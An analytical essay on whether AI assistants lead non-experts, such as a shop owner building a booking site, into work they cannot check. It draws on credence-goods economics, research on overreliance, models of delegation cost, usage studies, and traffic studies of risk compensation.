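# When AI assistance leads people into work they cannot check

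## What it takes to check work you could not have done

AI assistants write code, draft legal filings, interpret symptoms and prove theorems on request, so people now use them to produce work in fields they never studied. For example, a shop owner who has never programmed can ask an assistant for a booking site and have one within the hour. She books a test appointment, the slot disappears from the calendar, and a confirmation arrives in her inbox. But she cannot tell whether a stranger could read another customer's name and phone number by changing one digit in the confirmation page's web address, because the site looks the same to her either way.

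The shop owner is an outsider to programming because she is doing a programming task without training or practice in the field. A result is checkable for her if she could find its important errors with the knowledge, time and tools she has. By that standard, she can check the calendar on her site but not the protection of her customers' data. Whether assistants lead people like her to attempt more than they can check, and who bears the consequences when they do, depends first on what checking involves.

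### Doing and checking

Producing a result and checking it are separate abilities, and a person can have either one without the other.

| | Could check the result | Could not check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Could do the task | Adding up a restaurant bill | Bottling green beans at home |
| Could not do the task | Solving a hard sudoku, translating a joke | Securing a booking site |

A careful cook can follow a recipe for canning beans, but the toxin that causes botulism may be in a jar that looks, smells and tastes normal. Because she cannot detect the toxin herself, she checks that she held the right pressure for the right time.

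Someone who would never have finished a sudoku can check a completed one in a couple of minutes by confirming that each of the 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) contains every digit once and that the printed clues are still in place. This takes no skill at sudoku. A mathematical proof that a proof-checking program accepts is nearly the same. People also sensibly judge meals every day that they could not have cooked, so being unable to do the work does not by itself prevent someone from judging it.

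Whether the reader can check the translated joke depends on which property she cares about. She can find out whether it makes her dinner guests laugh by telling it, but she has no way to find out whether the Hungarian original was funny in the same way. The table therefore sorts properties of a piece of work, for a given person, and one piece of work can appear in several cells. The shop owner, for example, can check the prices and opening hours on her booking site but not the rules that decide who may read the database.

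### Four ways of checking

A person can inspect the work, wait for the outcome, run a proxy check, or ask someone who knows.

Inspection works when the person understands what she is looking at. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins by advising motorists to have the mechanic leave any part he replaces in the trunk. The old part is evidence to anyone that a replacement took place, but only a customer who knows what a worn part looks like can also tell whether the car needed a new one. Similarly, the shop owner can open her site's files and see that they contain code, but she can't judge whether the code is any good.

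Waiting for the outcome requires less knowledge, but problems can take a long time to appear. A badly drafted clause in a lease does nothing until the landlord invokes it. Problems can also be rare, so a quiet period may tell you very little. Suppose the booking site has a security flaw, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody exploits it and the owner hears about it. A site with this flaw would still go a year without a known incident about 89 per cent of the time. If the owner initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the site was flawed, a quiet year should lower her estimate only to 47 per cent.

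Sometimes you can never tell from the outcome whether work was necessary or done well. Winand Emons gives two examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997). If a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. If the shop owner's customers start getting scam messages, she will have the same trouble working out whether the leak was hers.

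A proxy check is a test that stands in for real evaluation, such as whether the program runs or the answer has citations. Engineers use proxies all the time, but they know roughly what each one leaves out. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents build specialised software for training and running AI models. The system first discards candidates that fail to compile or that disagree with a trusted reference, and only then runs broader tests. For one class of program, these included a comparison with a high-precision calculation and a run through 200 mathematics questions. According to the paper, each check gives evidence only about the properties and conditions it covers. The shop owner has only the most basic of these tests, which is whether the program runs.

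Citations are a proxy that can fail even readers who take them seriously. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of three commercial legal research tools, all of which linked their answers to sources. The versions tested gave hallucinated responses to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, though newer versions may do better. Some errors were invented cases, which a reader can catch by looking them up. Others were real cases that did not support the claim. To catch those, the reader has to do most of a lawyer's job, which means opening the judgment, working out whether the passage is a ruling or a passing remark, confirming that it is still good law, and comparing it with the tool's answer.

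That leaves asking someone who knows, which is how most people handle most of what they cannot judge. This costs money, and sometimes a second opinion is impractical. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) gives the example of diagnoses that require an invasive procedure, which few patients would undergo twice. The adviser may also profit from giving a particular answer. The second opinion also has to come from a different source than the first. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, which Karnatak and her co-authors retell, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which reaffirmed that they were real. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

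### Search, experience and credence

Economists have studied buyers in this position for half a century. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before she pays, from experience qualities, which she cannot. *Advertising as Information* gives the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. The buyer's main power over experience qualities is to refuse to buy the same brand again, which is effective for tuna, because people buy it every few weeks, but weak for a booking site.

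Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Repairs are the standard example. As Chiu and Karni put it, the customer can tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. This happens because the seller has expertise that the customer lacks, and because one firm can do both the diagnosis and the repair more cheaply than two, so the person who says what is wrong also sells the remedy.

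Some evidence suggests that buyers are worse off when they cannot check the work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss study in which an average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors might be healthier or less inclined to have surgery, so that comparison is weak evidence by itself. A field experiment with taxis in Athens, which Chiu and Karni cite, is stronger evidence because it studied the effect of what drivers thought their passengers knew. Drivers took passengers with poorer information about the best route on significantly longer detours.

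Not all of this carries over to AI assistants. The economists mostly write about sellers who cheat, typically by doing too much, so that the customer drives away in a working car but has paid for a repair it did not need. With the booking site, the assistant is more likely to have done too little. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic garage example, the customer notices insufficient work because the car still will not run, and he refuses to pay. The shop owner gets no such signal, because a site without proper access rules still takes bookings. She is worse placed than the motorist, whether the missing rules are an honest mistake or a fraud.

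He and colleagues apply the same three-way division to software that agents build to order, but add that software made for one customer may have no history of use by other people. If a popular booking service used by thousands of shops leaks, some of them will find out and complain. A newly generated site for one shop has no other users who could report a problem. They conclude that trust has to rest on the reputation, entry requirements and certification of the system that produces the software, as well as on tests of the individual product.

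Societies have long used licensing and liability to handle work that buyers cannot judge. Licensing requires professionals to be examined before they take on customers, so that customers need not examine each job. Liability makes the professional pay for bad work, which gives the one person able to check it a reason to do so. Dulleck and Kerschbamer count the physician's oath, its counterpart in law, and ordinary warranties as forms of liability, since all of them guard against treatment that falls short of what the customer needed.

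The replacement is only partial, and the models show where it gives out. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have an incentive to be honest if three conditions hold:

- customers are alike;
- taking a diagnosis to another firm for the repair costs too much to be worthwhile;
- either the customer can verify which treatment he got, or the law holds the expert liable for an insufficient one.

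Chiu and Karni keep the liability (the repair must fix the problem or the customer does not pay) but let customers differ in how burdensome they find searching and waiting. Their market has no equilibrium free of fraud. Liability stops the mechanic from doing too little, but he still prescribes too much. In practice, liability also has the same problems as waiting for the outcome, because a court can act only on a failure that somebody has noticed and traced.

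A web developer usually holds no licence, but she has a reputation to lose and a contract under which a client can sue her. A shop owner who builds her own site with an AI assistant gets the code without either of these safeguards.

### Overreliance and warranted reliance

Most research on people who accept bad output from AI uses the term overreliance, which means acting on an assistant's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite failure is underreliance, such as ignoring good advice because the system once made a mistake. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour. Trust is a state of mind, and people also rely on tools they half distrust, for instance to save time. Their example of overreliance is a programmer who defers to the system and accepts generated code with security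 holes, even if she has the expertise to act differently. The lawyers in Mata fit that description because they could have looked the cases up, but the shop owner does not, because she has no such expertise to set aside.

Her reliance may even be reasonable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a compact way to see this; "jagged" refers to systems that do well on one task and badly on its neighbour. The payoff from using the AI on task $x$ is

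$$U(x) = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{q},$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the expected squared error on that task and $q$ is larger when the stakes are low or verification is easy. Doing without the AI is worth 0, so using it pays whenever $\sigma^2(x)$ is below $q$. The model's key assumption is that users do not observe $\sigma^2(x)$ for the task in front of them. They may know how the system scores on benchmarks overall.

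In an invented example, $q$ is 1 and a user has ten tasks, nine with an error of 0.1 and one with an error of 4. The average payoff is 0.51, so if she cannot tell the tasks apart, she is better off using the AI for all ten than for none. But her payoff on the tenth is −3. If she could identify and skip that task, her average would rise to 0.81. Her overall level of trust was sound, and she lost out because she could not tell which task to skip.

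*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. A person overrelies if they do this more often than an ideally rational judge with the same information would. The paper divides the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

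A person can follow the AI at the ideal rate and still follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose they disagree ten times, and the AI is right in seven cases and the person in three. If she follows the AI seven times, her rate is ideal. But if she was right herself in two of those seven cases, she gets only six answers correct, one fewer than if she had always followed the AI.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. The loss was measured against an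 ideal judge who effectively knows the answers in the data, which overstates how well anyone could do, but Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative benchmark supports the same conclusions.

Even this framework doesn't cover the shop owner. It assumes that people can form their own answer to compare with the AI's, as the test-takers could. She has no alternative booking site in mind, so there are no disagreements to count.

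Karnatak and colleagues ask instead about warranted reliance, meaning whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, or to verify, contest or reject it. Two people may accept the same correct answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because the interface made accepting easy, and counting their choices would not reveal the difference. For reliance to be warranted, they argue, a system must make the limits of its competence visible, let users inspect and challenge the basis of its output, and treat them as people whose own knowledge counts. They do not offer a way to score systems against this standard. They also look for the grounds mainly in the system, although grounds can come from elsewhere. A security tester hired for a day could give the shop owner good reason to rely on her site without any change to the assistant.

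Karnatak and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of deference. Some users defer because accepting the output is easiest, and some because they have reliable signals that it is sound. Others show misinformed deference, which means they pay close attention to signals that are misleading. Urging these users to take more care may only make them more confident. For example, a careful shop owner might make twenty test bookings before she opens her site to the public. Each booking that goes through makes her more confident, but none of them tests who else can read the list of bookings.

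## How cheaper work widens what people attempt

The shop owner could have paid a web developer, subscribed to a ready-made booking service or kept taking bookings by phone instead of building her own site. The assistant made building it herself the cheap option. Whether assistants lead people into work they cannot check depends partly on choices like hers, which depend on what a task costs and which parts of that cost the person pays.

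### What a task costs

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, model the choice between two ways of using AI. In a conversation, the user asks a question, reads the answer, acts on it and comes back with the next question. With an agent, she describes the whole job once and the agent carries out the steps. A step is a small unit of work, such as one lookup, one calculation or one run of a program. A task of $s$ steps costs

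$$C(s) = f + m\,s,$$

where $f$ is a fixed cost that the user pays once per task and $m$ is the cost of each step.

Conversation has a low fixed cost, because typing a question takes seconds, but each step is expensive because the user has to plan it, read the reply and do the work. An agent has a higher fixed cost, because the user must specify the job carefully and later review the result, but each step is cheap. The agent is the cheaper choice for any task longer than

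$$s^{*} = \frac{f_{\text{agent}} - f_{\text{conversational}}}{m_{\text{conversational}} - m_{\text{agent}}}.$$

Suppose conversation has $f = 1$ and $m = 2$, and the agent has $f = 10$ and $m = 0.2$. Then $s^{*} = 9/1.8 = 5$. A user is better off asking a two-step question in conversation, for a total of 5 instead of 10.4, and delegating a twenty-step job to the agent, for a total of 14 instead of 41.

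In the model, the user also has a limited budget and chooses the set of tasks with the highest total value that fits within it. Access to an agent can make longer tasks feasible, and it never rules out a task she could already do, because she can still use conversation. With a budget of 15 units for one task, she could complete seven steps by conversation or 25 with the agent. This is the basic argument for expecting scope expansion, an increase in the range of tasks a person attempts.

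Yang and colleagues assume that a longer task is worth at least as much as a shorter one, and that the user receives the full value as soon as all the steps are complete and nothing before then. The model doesn't account for a task that is finished but wrong, such as a booking site that takes bookings but leaks phone numbers.

### Leaving out the review

The agent's fixed cost covers both describing the job and reviewing the result. The following extension is not in Yang and colleagues' paper. If describing the job takes 4 of the 10 units and reviewing the result takes 6, a user who cannot review the result skips that step, so her fixed cost is 4 and her threshold falls to $3/1.8$, or about 1.7 steps.

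| Steps in the task | Conversation | Agent, with review | Agent, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 20 | 41 | 14 | 8 |

Skipping the review also changes which tasks a person can take on. Someone with 8 units can delegate a twenty-step job if they skip the review, but cannot use the agent for anything if they insist on reviewing, because delegating and reviewing together take 10 units before the first step.

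Checking the site is more expensive for the shop owner because, as an outsider, she would have to study the field or hire an expert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* treats affordable verification as a separate condition that a task must meet before it makes sense to hand it to AI. Experienced people check faster but also charge more, so expert checking gets more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed. But the shop owner doesn't have to buy any checking. If a security tester would cost her 60 units, she can get an unchecked site for 8 or a checked one for 68, and the two look identical to her.

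But the cheaper site costs more than it seems to. Suppose an unreviewed site has a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault that a competent reviewer would have found and fixed, and the fault costs 40 units. The expected loss is 12, which raises the real cost of the unreviewed site from 8 to 20, compared with 14 for someone who can do the review herself. The shop owner sees only the 8, because she has no good way to estimate the chance of a fault. Some of the loss may also fall on her customers. Skipping the review can still be sensible if hiring an expert would cost more than the expected loss, as it would here, or if little depends on the result, as with a script that somebody will run once and delete.

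Dropping the review only for the agent is reasonable because in a conversation an outsider has to carry out the steps herself, even if she accepts the answers without checking them. A shop owner working from a chatbot's instructions would have had to install a database, paste code into the right files and make sense of the error messages, and she might well have given up at the first of these. Each step took so much effort that the threshold hardly mattered, because conversation was never a realistic way for her to build the site. The agent removes the steps at which she would have got stuck. Getting stuck would have been unpleasant, but it would have shown her that she was out of her depth.

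In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) reach a related result for employees without assuming that anyone is careless or overconfident. In their model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the output. Workers differ in how many errors they find with the same effort. A worker who finds an error redoes the task herself.

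In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and failure costs her 6. The employer has more at stake, with 14 to gain and 12 to lose, and also bears 30 per cent of the worker's effort costs. If doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units, the paper's equations give these results:

| | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to employer |
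|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates, poor at checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates, good at checking | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Both workers gain by delegating to the AI. The worker who is poor at checking makes no effort to verify the AI's work, because she would find too few errors to make the effort worthwhile. Her employer ends up worse off than before the AI was available. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking ability can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

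Unlike the shop owner, these employees could all have done the task themselves. In the basic version of the model, catching an error is useful only because the worker can then redo the task, so a person who cannot do the task never looks for errors. In practice, the shop owner could send the work back to the assistant or call a developer, but only if she suspected a problem.

### What Perplexity's records show

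Yang and colleagues looked for scope expansion in the usage records of Perplexity, an AI company that employs three of the four authors. Perplexity's Search product answers questions with short, cited texts. Its Computer product, released in February 2026, is an agent that browses, writes code, creates files and operates other online services. The data cover three months from late February 2026. They note that power users and paying subscribers were over-represented in this period.

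The authors first estimated how much time the agent, Computer, saves on a task. Across 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person gave Computer and Search nearly the same opening request, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes and Search for 33 seconds. They estimate that a person would need 269 minutes to finish one of these tasks with Search and 36 minutes with Computer. The 36 minutes include 26 for the agent's work and an assumed 10 for the user to write the request and review the output. How much reviewing people actually did is unknown, but writing and reviewing could take 24 times as long as assumed before the time saving disappeared, so the agent is probably faster even with a careful review.

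The evidence on scope comes from a sample of 8,000 people who used both Search and Computer, 1,000 from each of eight occupational groups. On average, 50 per cent of a person's Search queries fell outside their own group, compared with 59 per cent of their Computer queries. The gap was 19 percentage points for management and entrepreneurship and 13 for digital technology, but only 2 for public service and 1 for financial services.

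The researchers did not have these people's job titles, so they inferred each person's occupation from her most common search topic. This can create a gap even if her behaviour never changes. Suppose a user is equally likely to ask about health or finance, whichever tool she uses. If six of her ten searches happen to be about health and four about finance, she is classed as a health worker, and 40 per cent of her searches fall outside her field. Her agent queries were not used to choose that label and split evenly, so 50 per cent of them fall outside it. Chance alone has produced a ten-point gap, although it matters less for people with many searches. The researchers also classified the two kinds of query differently. A language model assigned each Computer query directly to an occupational group, while a Search query's group followed from its topic label. Some of the nine-point gap may therefore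 come from these methods.

Other studies have also had trouble classifying requests without knowing the person's job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of American workers with earlier studies that had sorted Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot chats into work tasks. More than 15 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations had been classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer polishing a brief is doing legal work, but someone who sees only the chat may classify it as editing. The paper did not study Perplexity, but a manager who asks Computer for a staffing spreadsheet could similarly be counted as doing finance work outside their own occupation.

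Their own survey cannot show people leaving their occupations either, because it covers only the ten most important tasks in each worker's own occupation. But it does show that workers whose jobs include tasks for which AI use is common are also more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people learn the tool once, for a task where the benefit is obvious, and then try it elsewhere. The effort of learning would be a third kind of fixed cost, and the shop owner may have made that effort long ago, when she used an assistant to write her newsletter.

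Yang and colleagues also measured scope by comparing one Computer query and one Search query from each of 5,000 people. They used a language model to match the queries to the nearly 19,000 occupation-specific tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Twenty-three per cent of the Computer queries involved at least one task that appeared in none of the 5,000 searches.

The 23 per cent of requests were not necessarily new to the people who made them. The comparison includes only one search per person, and the catalogue has almost four times as many tasks as there were searches, so many tasks would be missing from the searches by chance. With a coarser list of about 2,000 activities the share drops to 5 per cent, and with a list of 332 it drops below 1 per cent. The tasks that set Computer apart were mostly building software and websites, writing manuals and drawing charts.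 An accountant who has drawn her own charts for ten years would have had little reason to ask a search product for one.

I find two other results in the paper more telling.

In the same sample, 51 per cent of Computer queries needed real expertise in three or more fields, compared with 17 per cent of Search queries, and few people know three fields well. Some of the 25 active Computer users interviewed for the same study described building software modules without a technical background or preparing legal work without legal training. Such interviews cannot measure how common this is, but these users were clearly working outside their own fields.

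### Two studies inside companies

A researcher on site knows who does which job, so she can see when people take on someone else's work. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) describe an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

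Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People also attempted work that they would have outsourced, put off or avoided. They described this as "just trying things", but Ranganathan and Ye found that these experiments together widened their jobs.

The company's engineers spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding work that colleagues had produced with AI. They coached people who were vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI and accepting the code it writes with little or no reading. They also finished colleagues' half-complete pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Much of this happened informally, in chat threads or at somebody's desk.

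In the cost example, a product manager at this company spends the 4 units on delegating and an engineer spends the 6 on review. The product manager's threshold is therefore 1.7 steps, the same as the shop owner's, even though the company spends the full 10. Unlike the shop owner, the company had engineers who could catch the mistakes.

Ranganathan and Ye's study is good evidence that scope expansion happens, but weak evidence of its extent. They studied one company in an industry that adopts AI eagerly, had no comparison group, and did not report in the article how many people took on work outside their jobs.

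Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

Much of that 27 per cent was work that engineers could have done before but would not have found time for, such as documentation, tests, dashboards and exploratory work. The interviews contain clearer cases of scope expansion. Engineers who normally work on the hidden parts of a system built user interfaces, and one employee reported working capably on databases and other code that they would previously have been "scared to touch". A senior engineer said the tools were making junior engineers "more bold" in the projects they took on.

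The 27 per cent figure is the respondents' own guess about what they would have done without Claude. Their answers were not anonymous, their employer sells the product, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are far less capable than the models of late 2026, so the share could be quite different today.

### Growth outside software development

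OpenAI's agent Codex began as a programming tool. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, reports that Codex's weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with faster growth among non-developers than among developers. This growth started from a low base, and even in June 2026, fewer than 1 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT or Codex on a personal account had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

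The growth among non-developers shows a programming tool spreading to other kinds of work, rather than outsiders taking up programming. An automated classifier labelled each request, and each user received the label that appeared most often in their requests over the previous 30 days. Requests for software development carry the developer label, so a shop owner who spends a month building a booking site counts as a developer. The non-developers are people who mostly asked for other things, such as documents, spreadsheets or help with a hobby. Any outsiders who mainly use the tool to program are counted as developers.

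The same study contains evidence that people are delegating larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6 per cent. The figures come from a 0.1 per cent sample of individual accounts whose users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the times are rough estimates that a language model made from the text of the requests.

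Bigger jobs make skipping the review more tempting. Yang and colleagues treat the effort of review as fixed, but a long contract takes longer to read than a short one. Suppose that review in the earlier example takes 0.6 units of effort per step instead of a flat 6. A ten-step job then takes 12 units with review and 6 without, while a forty-step job takes 36 with review and 12 without. Skipping review saves half the effort on the smaller job and two thirds on the larger one.

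People may also start much more than they finish. Yang and colleagues cite research by Demirer and co-authors on more than 100,000 developers, in which autonomous coding agents raised coding activity by 180 per cent. The gain in released software was only 30 per cent, which fits with people being the bottleneck at later stages. A software company reviews and approves code before releasing it, whereas the shop owner can put her site online the same afternoon.

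### An experiment that found little change

The best-designed study of whether AI assistance widens what people attempt detected no change in the quantity or mix of their tasks. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly selected workers received Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, inside the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email.

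The assistant was assigned at random, so eagerness to try new things cannot explain the result, though it might explain the results at Anthropic or among Perplexity's early customers. In Yang and colleagues' model, people who save two hours a week should spend them on tasks they did not have time for before. The data showed no sign that these workers did.

Part of the reason may be the limits of the researchers' data, which covered time spent in each program, email threads answered and documents completed. If a marketing employee drafted a contract instead of a press release, the data would still show one completed document. Workers with Copilot also had more long stretches away from email, but the data cannot fully show what they did during that time.

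The tool and the setting matter too. The tool was an early assistant for email, meetings and documents, and it could not build software from a description. Most participants also had few close colleagues with access to it. Dillon and colleagues found that people changed habits they controlled themselves, such as how they handled their inbox, but mostly didn't change things that required agreement with others, such as meetings. Taking over part of a colleague's job also requires agreement. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, everyone had access to AI tools, which may have made agreement easier to reach.

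The experiment is therefore strong evidence that giving people an assistant does not automatically widen their jobs, at least within six months. It is weaker evidence about agents, and weaker still about people who work for themselves, such as the shop owner, who needed nobody's permission to start doing web development.

### Is the new work easy to verify?

In interpreting their results, Yang and colleagues suggest that agents help people move into unfamiliar fields and take on tasks that take a lot of work but are "relatively easy to verify". If so, people could check most of the new work even if they could never have done it themselves, as with a completed sudoku.

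Their model gives no reason to expect this. It assumes that every task an agent performs takes the same fixed effort to review, whether it is a chart or a contract. Suppose instead that reviewing the chart takes 1 unit of effort and reviewing the contract takes 20. Someone who reviews her work should then lean towards tasks that are easy to check, such as the chart. Someone who skips the review has no such reason to avoid the contract.

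The usage records also do not show whether people could have recognised a wrong answer. In 1,000 pairs of longer sessions, 10.5 per cent of follow-up messages to Computer were classified as requests for some kind of verification, compared with 9.7 per cent of those to Search, but this measures only how often people raised the subject with the AI. The estimate of the agent's higher fixed cost is based on the number of characters people typed, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out the cost of verification.

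They also report that users showed clear dissatisfaction with 1.3 per cent of Computer's responses, against 2.9 per cent of Search's. They judged dissatisfaction from what the user did next, such as correcting the output, reporting an error or asking again. But users can only complain about faults they notice. The shop owner would count as satisfied with a site that exposes her customers' phone numbers. A low complaint rate could mean that the work is good or that its faults are hard to see, so we need separate evidence to judge the quality of outsiders' work.

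A direct test would give people finished work containing known errors and record which ones they found. It would also need to record what each person knows about the field, because that affects how easily they can verify the work. Johnston and colleagues describe software as "comparatively easy to verify", which is fair for a programmer who can write tests and read the code. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and recognising the danger took experience.

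Some people choose work they can check. Anthropic's engineers said they tended to delegate tasks whose correctness they could "relatively easily sniff-check", and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Some used Claude only where they could follow everything it did, while others used it specifically for tools they did not know well, usually when the task seemed simple. Someone new to a field may misjudge whether a task in it is simple.

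For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, where the people using AI also had to answer for the results. Most of the effort went into making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, and drafting itself was rarely the hard part. Workers checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and kept some decisions for themselves. They also repaired drafts that got local institutions, language or places wrong. When the repairs took more work than the draft was worth, some stopped using AI for that task.

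The paper appeared in October 2026, but its interviews date from July to October 2023, so drafts from newer models may need fewer repairs. Still, the effort of review limited what these workers attempted. They could often see what was wrong with a draft and would have had to explain it to the client, so they reviewed the work and gave up when that took too much effort. The shop owner also has to answer to customers, but she cannot see the faults that would make her give up.

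## What research on risk compensation predicts

Risk compensation means behaving less cautiously because a protective measure makes an activity seem safer. When a new device makes driving safer, for example, drivers may give up some of the added safety to arrive sooner. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the shorter stopping distance and leave less room.

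An assistant might have a similar effect if people respond to better results by taking on riskier work. Decades of research on cars and helmets give some idea of how large such responses usually are.

### Partial offset or a fixed target

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the theory its best-known form in 1975. In his model, drivers are rational and want both safety and what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safety device reduces the danger added by each bit of extra speed, so drivers choose to go faster. They may still end up safer than before, but the model does not predict how much of the safety gain they give up.

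Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. On this theory, someone with a safer car drives more dangerously until they are back at their target. Only changing the target can make a lasting difference, so Wilde suggested measures such as rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

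Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, offers a way to put both theories on one scale:

$$\Delta S_{\text{actual}} = (1 + f)\,\Delta S_{\text{expected}}$$

Here $\Delta S_{\text{expected}}$ is the percentage improvement in safety that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour, $\Delta S_{\text{actual}}$ is the improvement that occurs, and $f$ measures how behaviour responds. The offset, the share of the expected gain lost to changed behaviour, equals $-f$. Suppose a device would cut deaths from 10 to 5 per ten million trips if everyone drove as before.

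| Drivers' response | Deaths per ten million trips | $f$ | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Somewhat faster driving, as Peltzman's model allows | 7 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Return to the old risk, as Wilde predicts | 10 | −1 | 100% |
| More added danger than the device removed | 12 | −1.4 | 140% |

A lasting fall in drivers' own risk would be evidence against Wilde's theory but not Peltzman's. Total deaths are less informative, because they could stay the same while fewer drivers and more pedestrians die. A good test therefore measures harm to people with the protection separately from harm to everyone else.

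Supporters of homeostasis often point to Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, and accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. But this also fits the weaker theory, because drivers may have taken more care until the roads felt familiar. Evans thinks long-term records refute the stronger theory, and he compares continued debate about it to debating whether the earth is flat. American traffic deaths per mile were more than 900 per cent higher in 1921 than in 1988, and he argues that no reasonable correction for crash type or travel time could bring such differences close to zero.

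He allows that drivers might keep a constant *feeling* of safety. Wilde's target concerns perceived risk, and critics complain that Wilde never explained how to measure it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) distinguishes compensation from homeostasis. It treats compensation as observable behavior, such as standing closer to a person in a mask, and homeostasis as one possible psychological cause. People did stand closer, but the compensation was at best partial.

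### Drivers and the people around them

Peltzman tested his theory on American rules from the 1960s that required safety equipment such as seat belts and padded instrument panels. Using accident data from 1947 to 1972, he projected how many people would have died without the rules. According to Vrolix, he found no reduction in the highway death rate. Some of the burden had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged property had increased.

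Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, reached a different conclusion after extending the data to 1981 and accounting for further influences, including truck traffic, car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some offsetting behaviour, since deaths among pedestrians and cyclists were higher than expected, but the increase was far smaller than the number of lives saved inside cars.

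Other analysts disagreed about the size of the offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes and estimated that the rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths. Cars covered by the rules also had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of the shift Peltzman reported. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an offset large enough to matter, although they could not estimate it precisely.

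National death rates also depend on drinking, incomes, road building and the number of young drivers, so results vary with which factors the analyst includes. Peltzman's complete offset has held up poorly, but these studies don't rule out a partial one.

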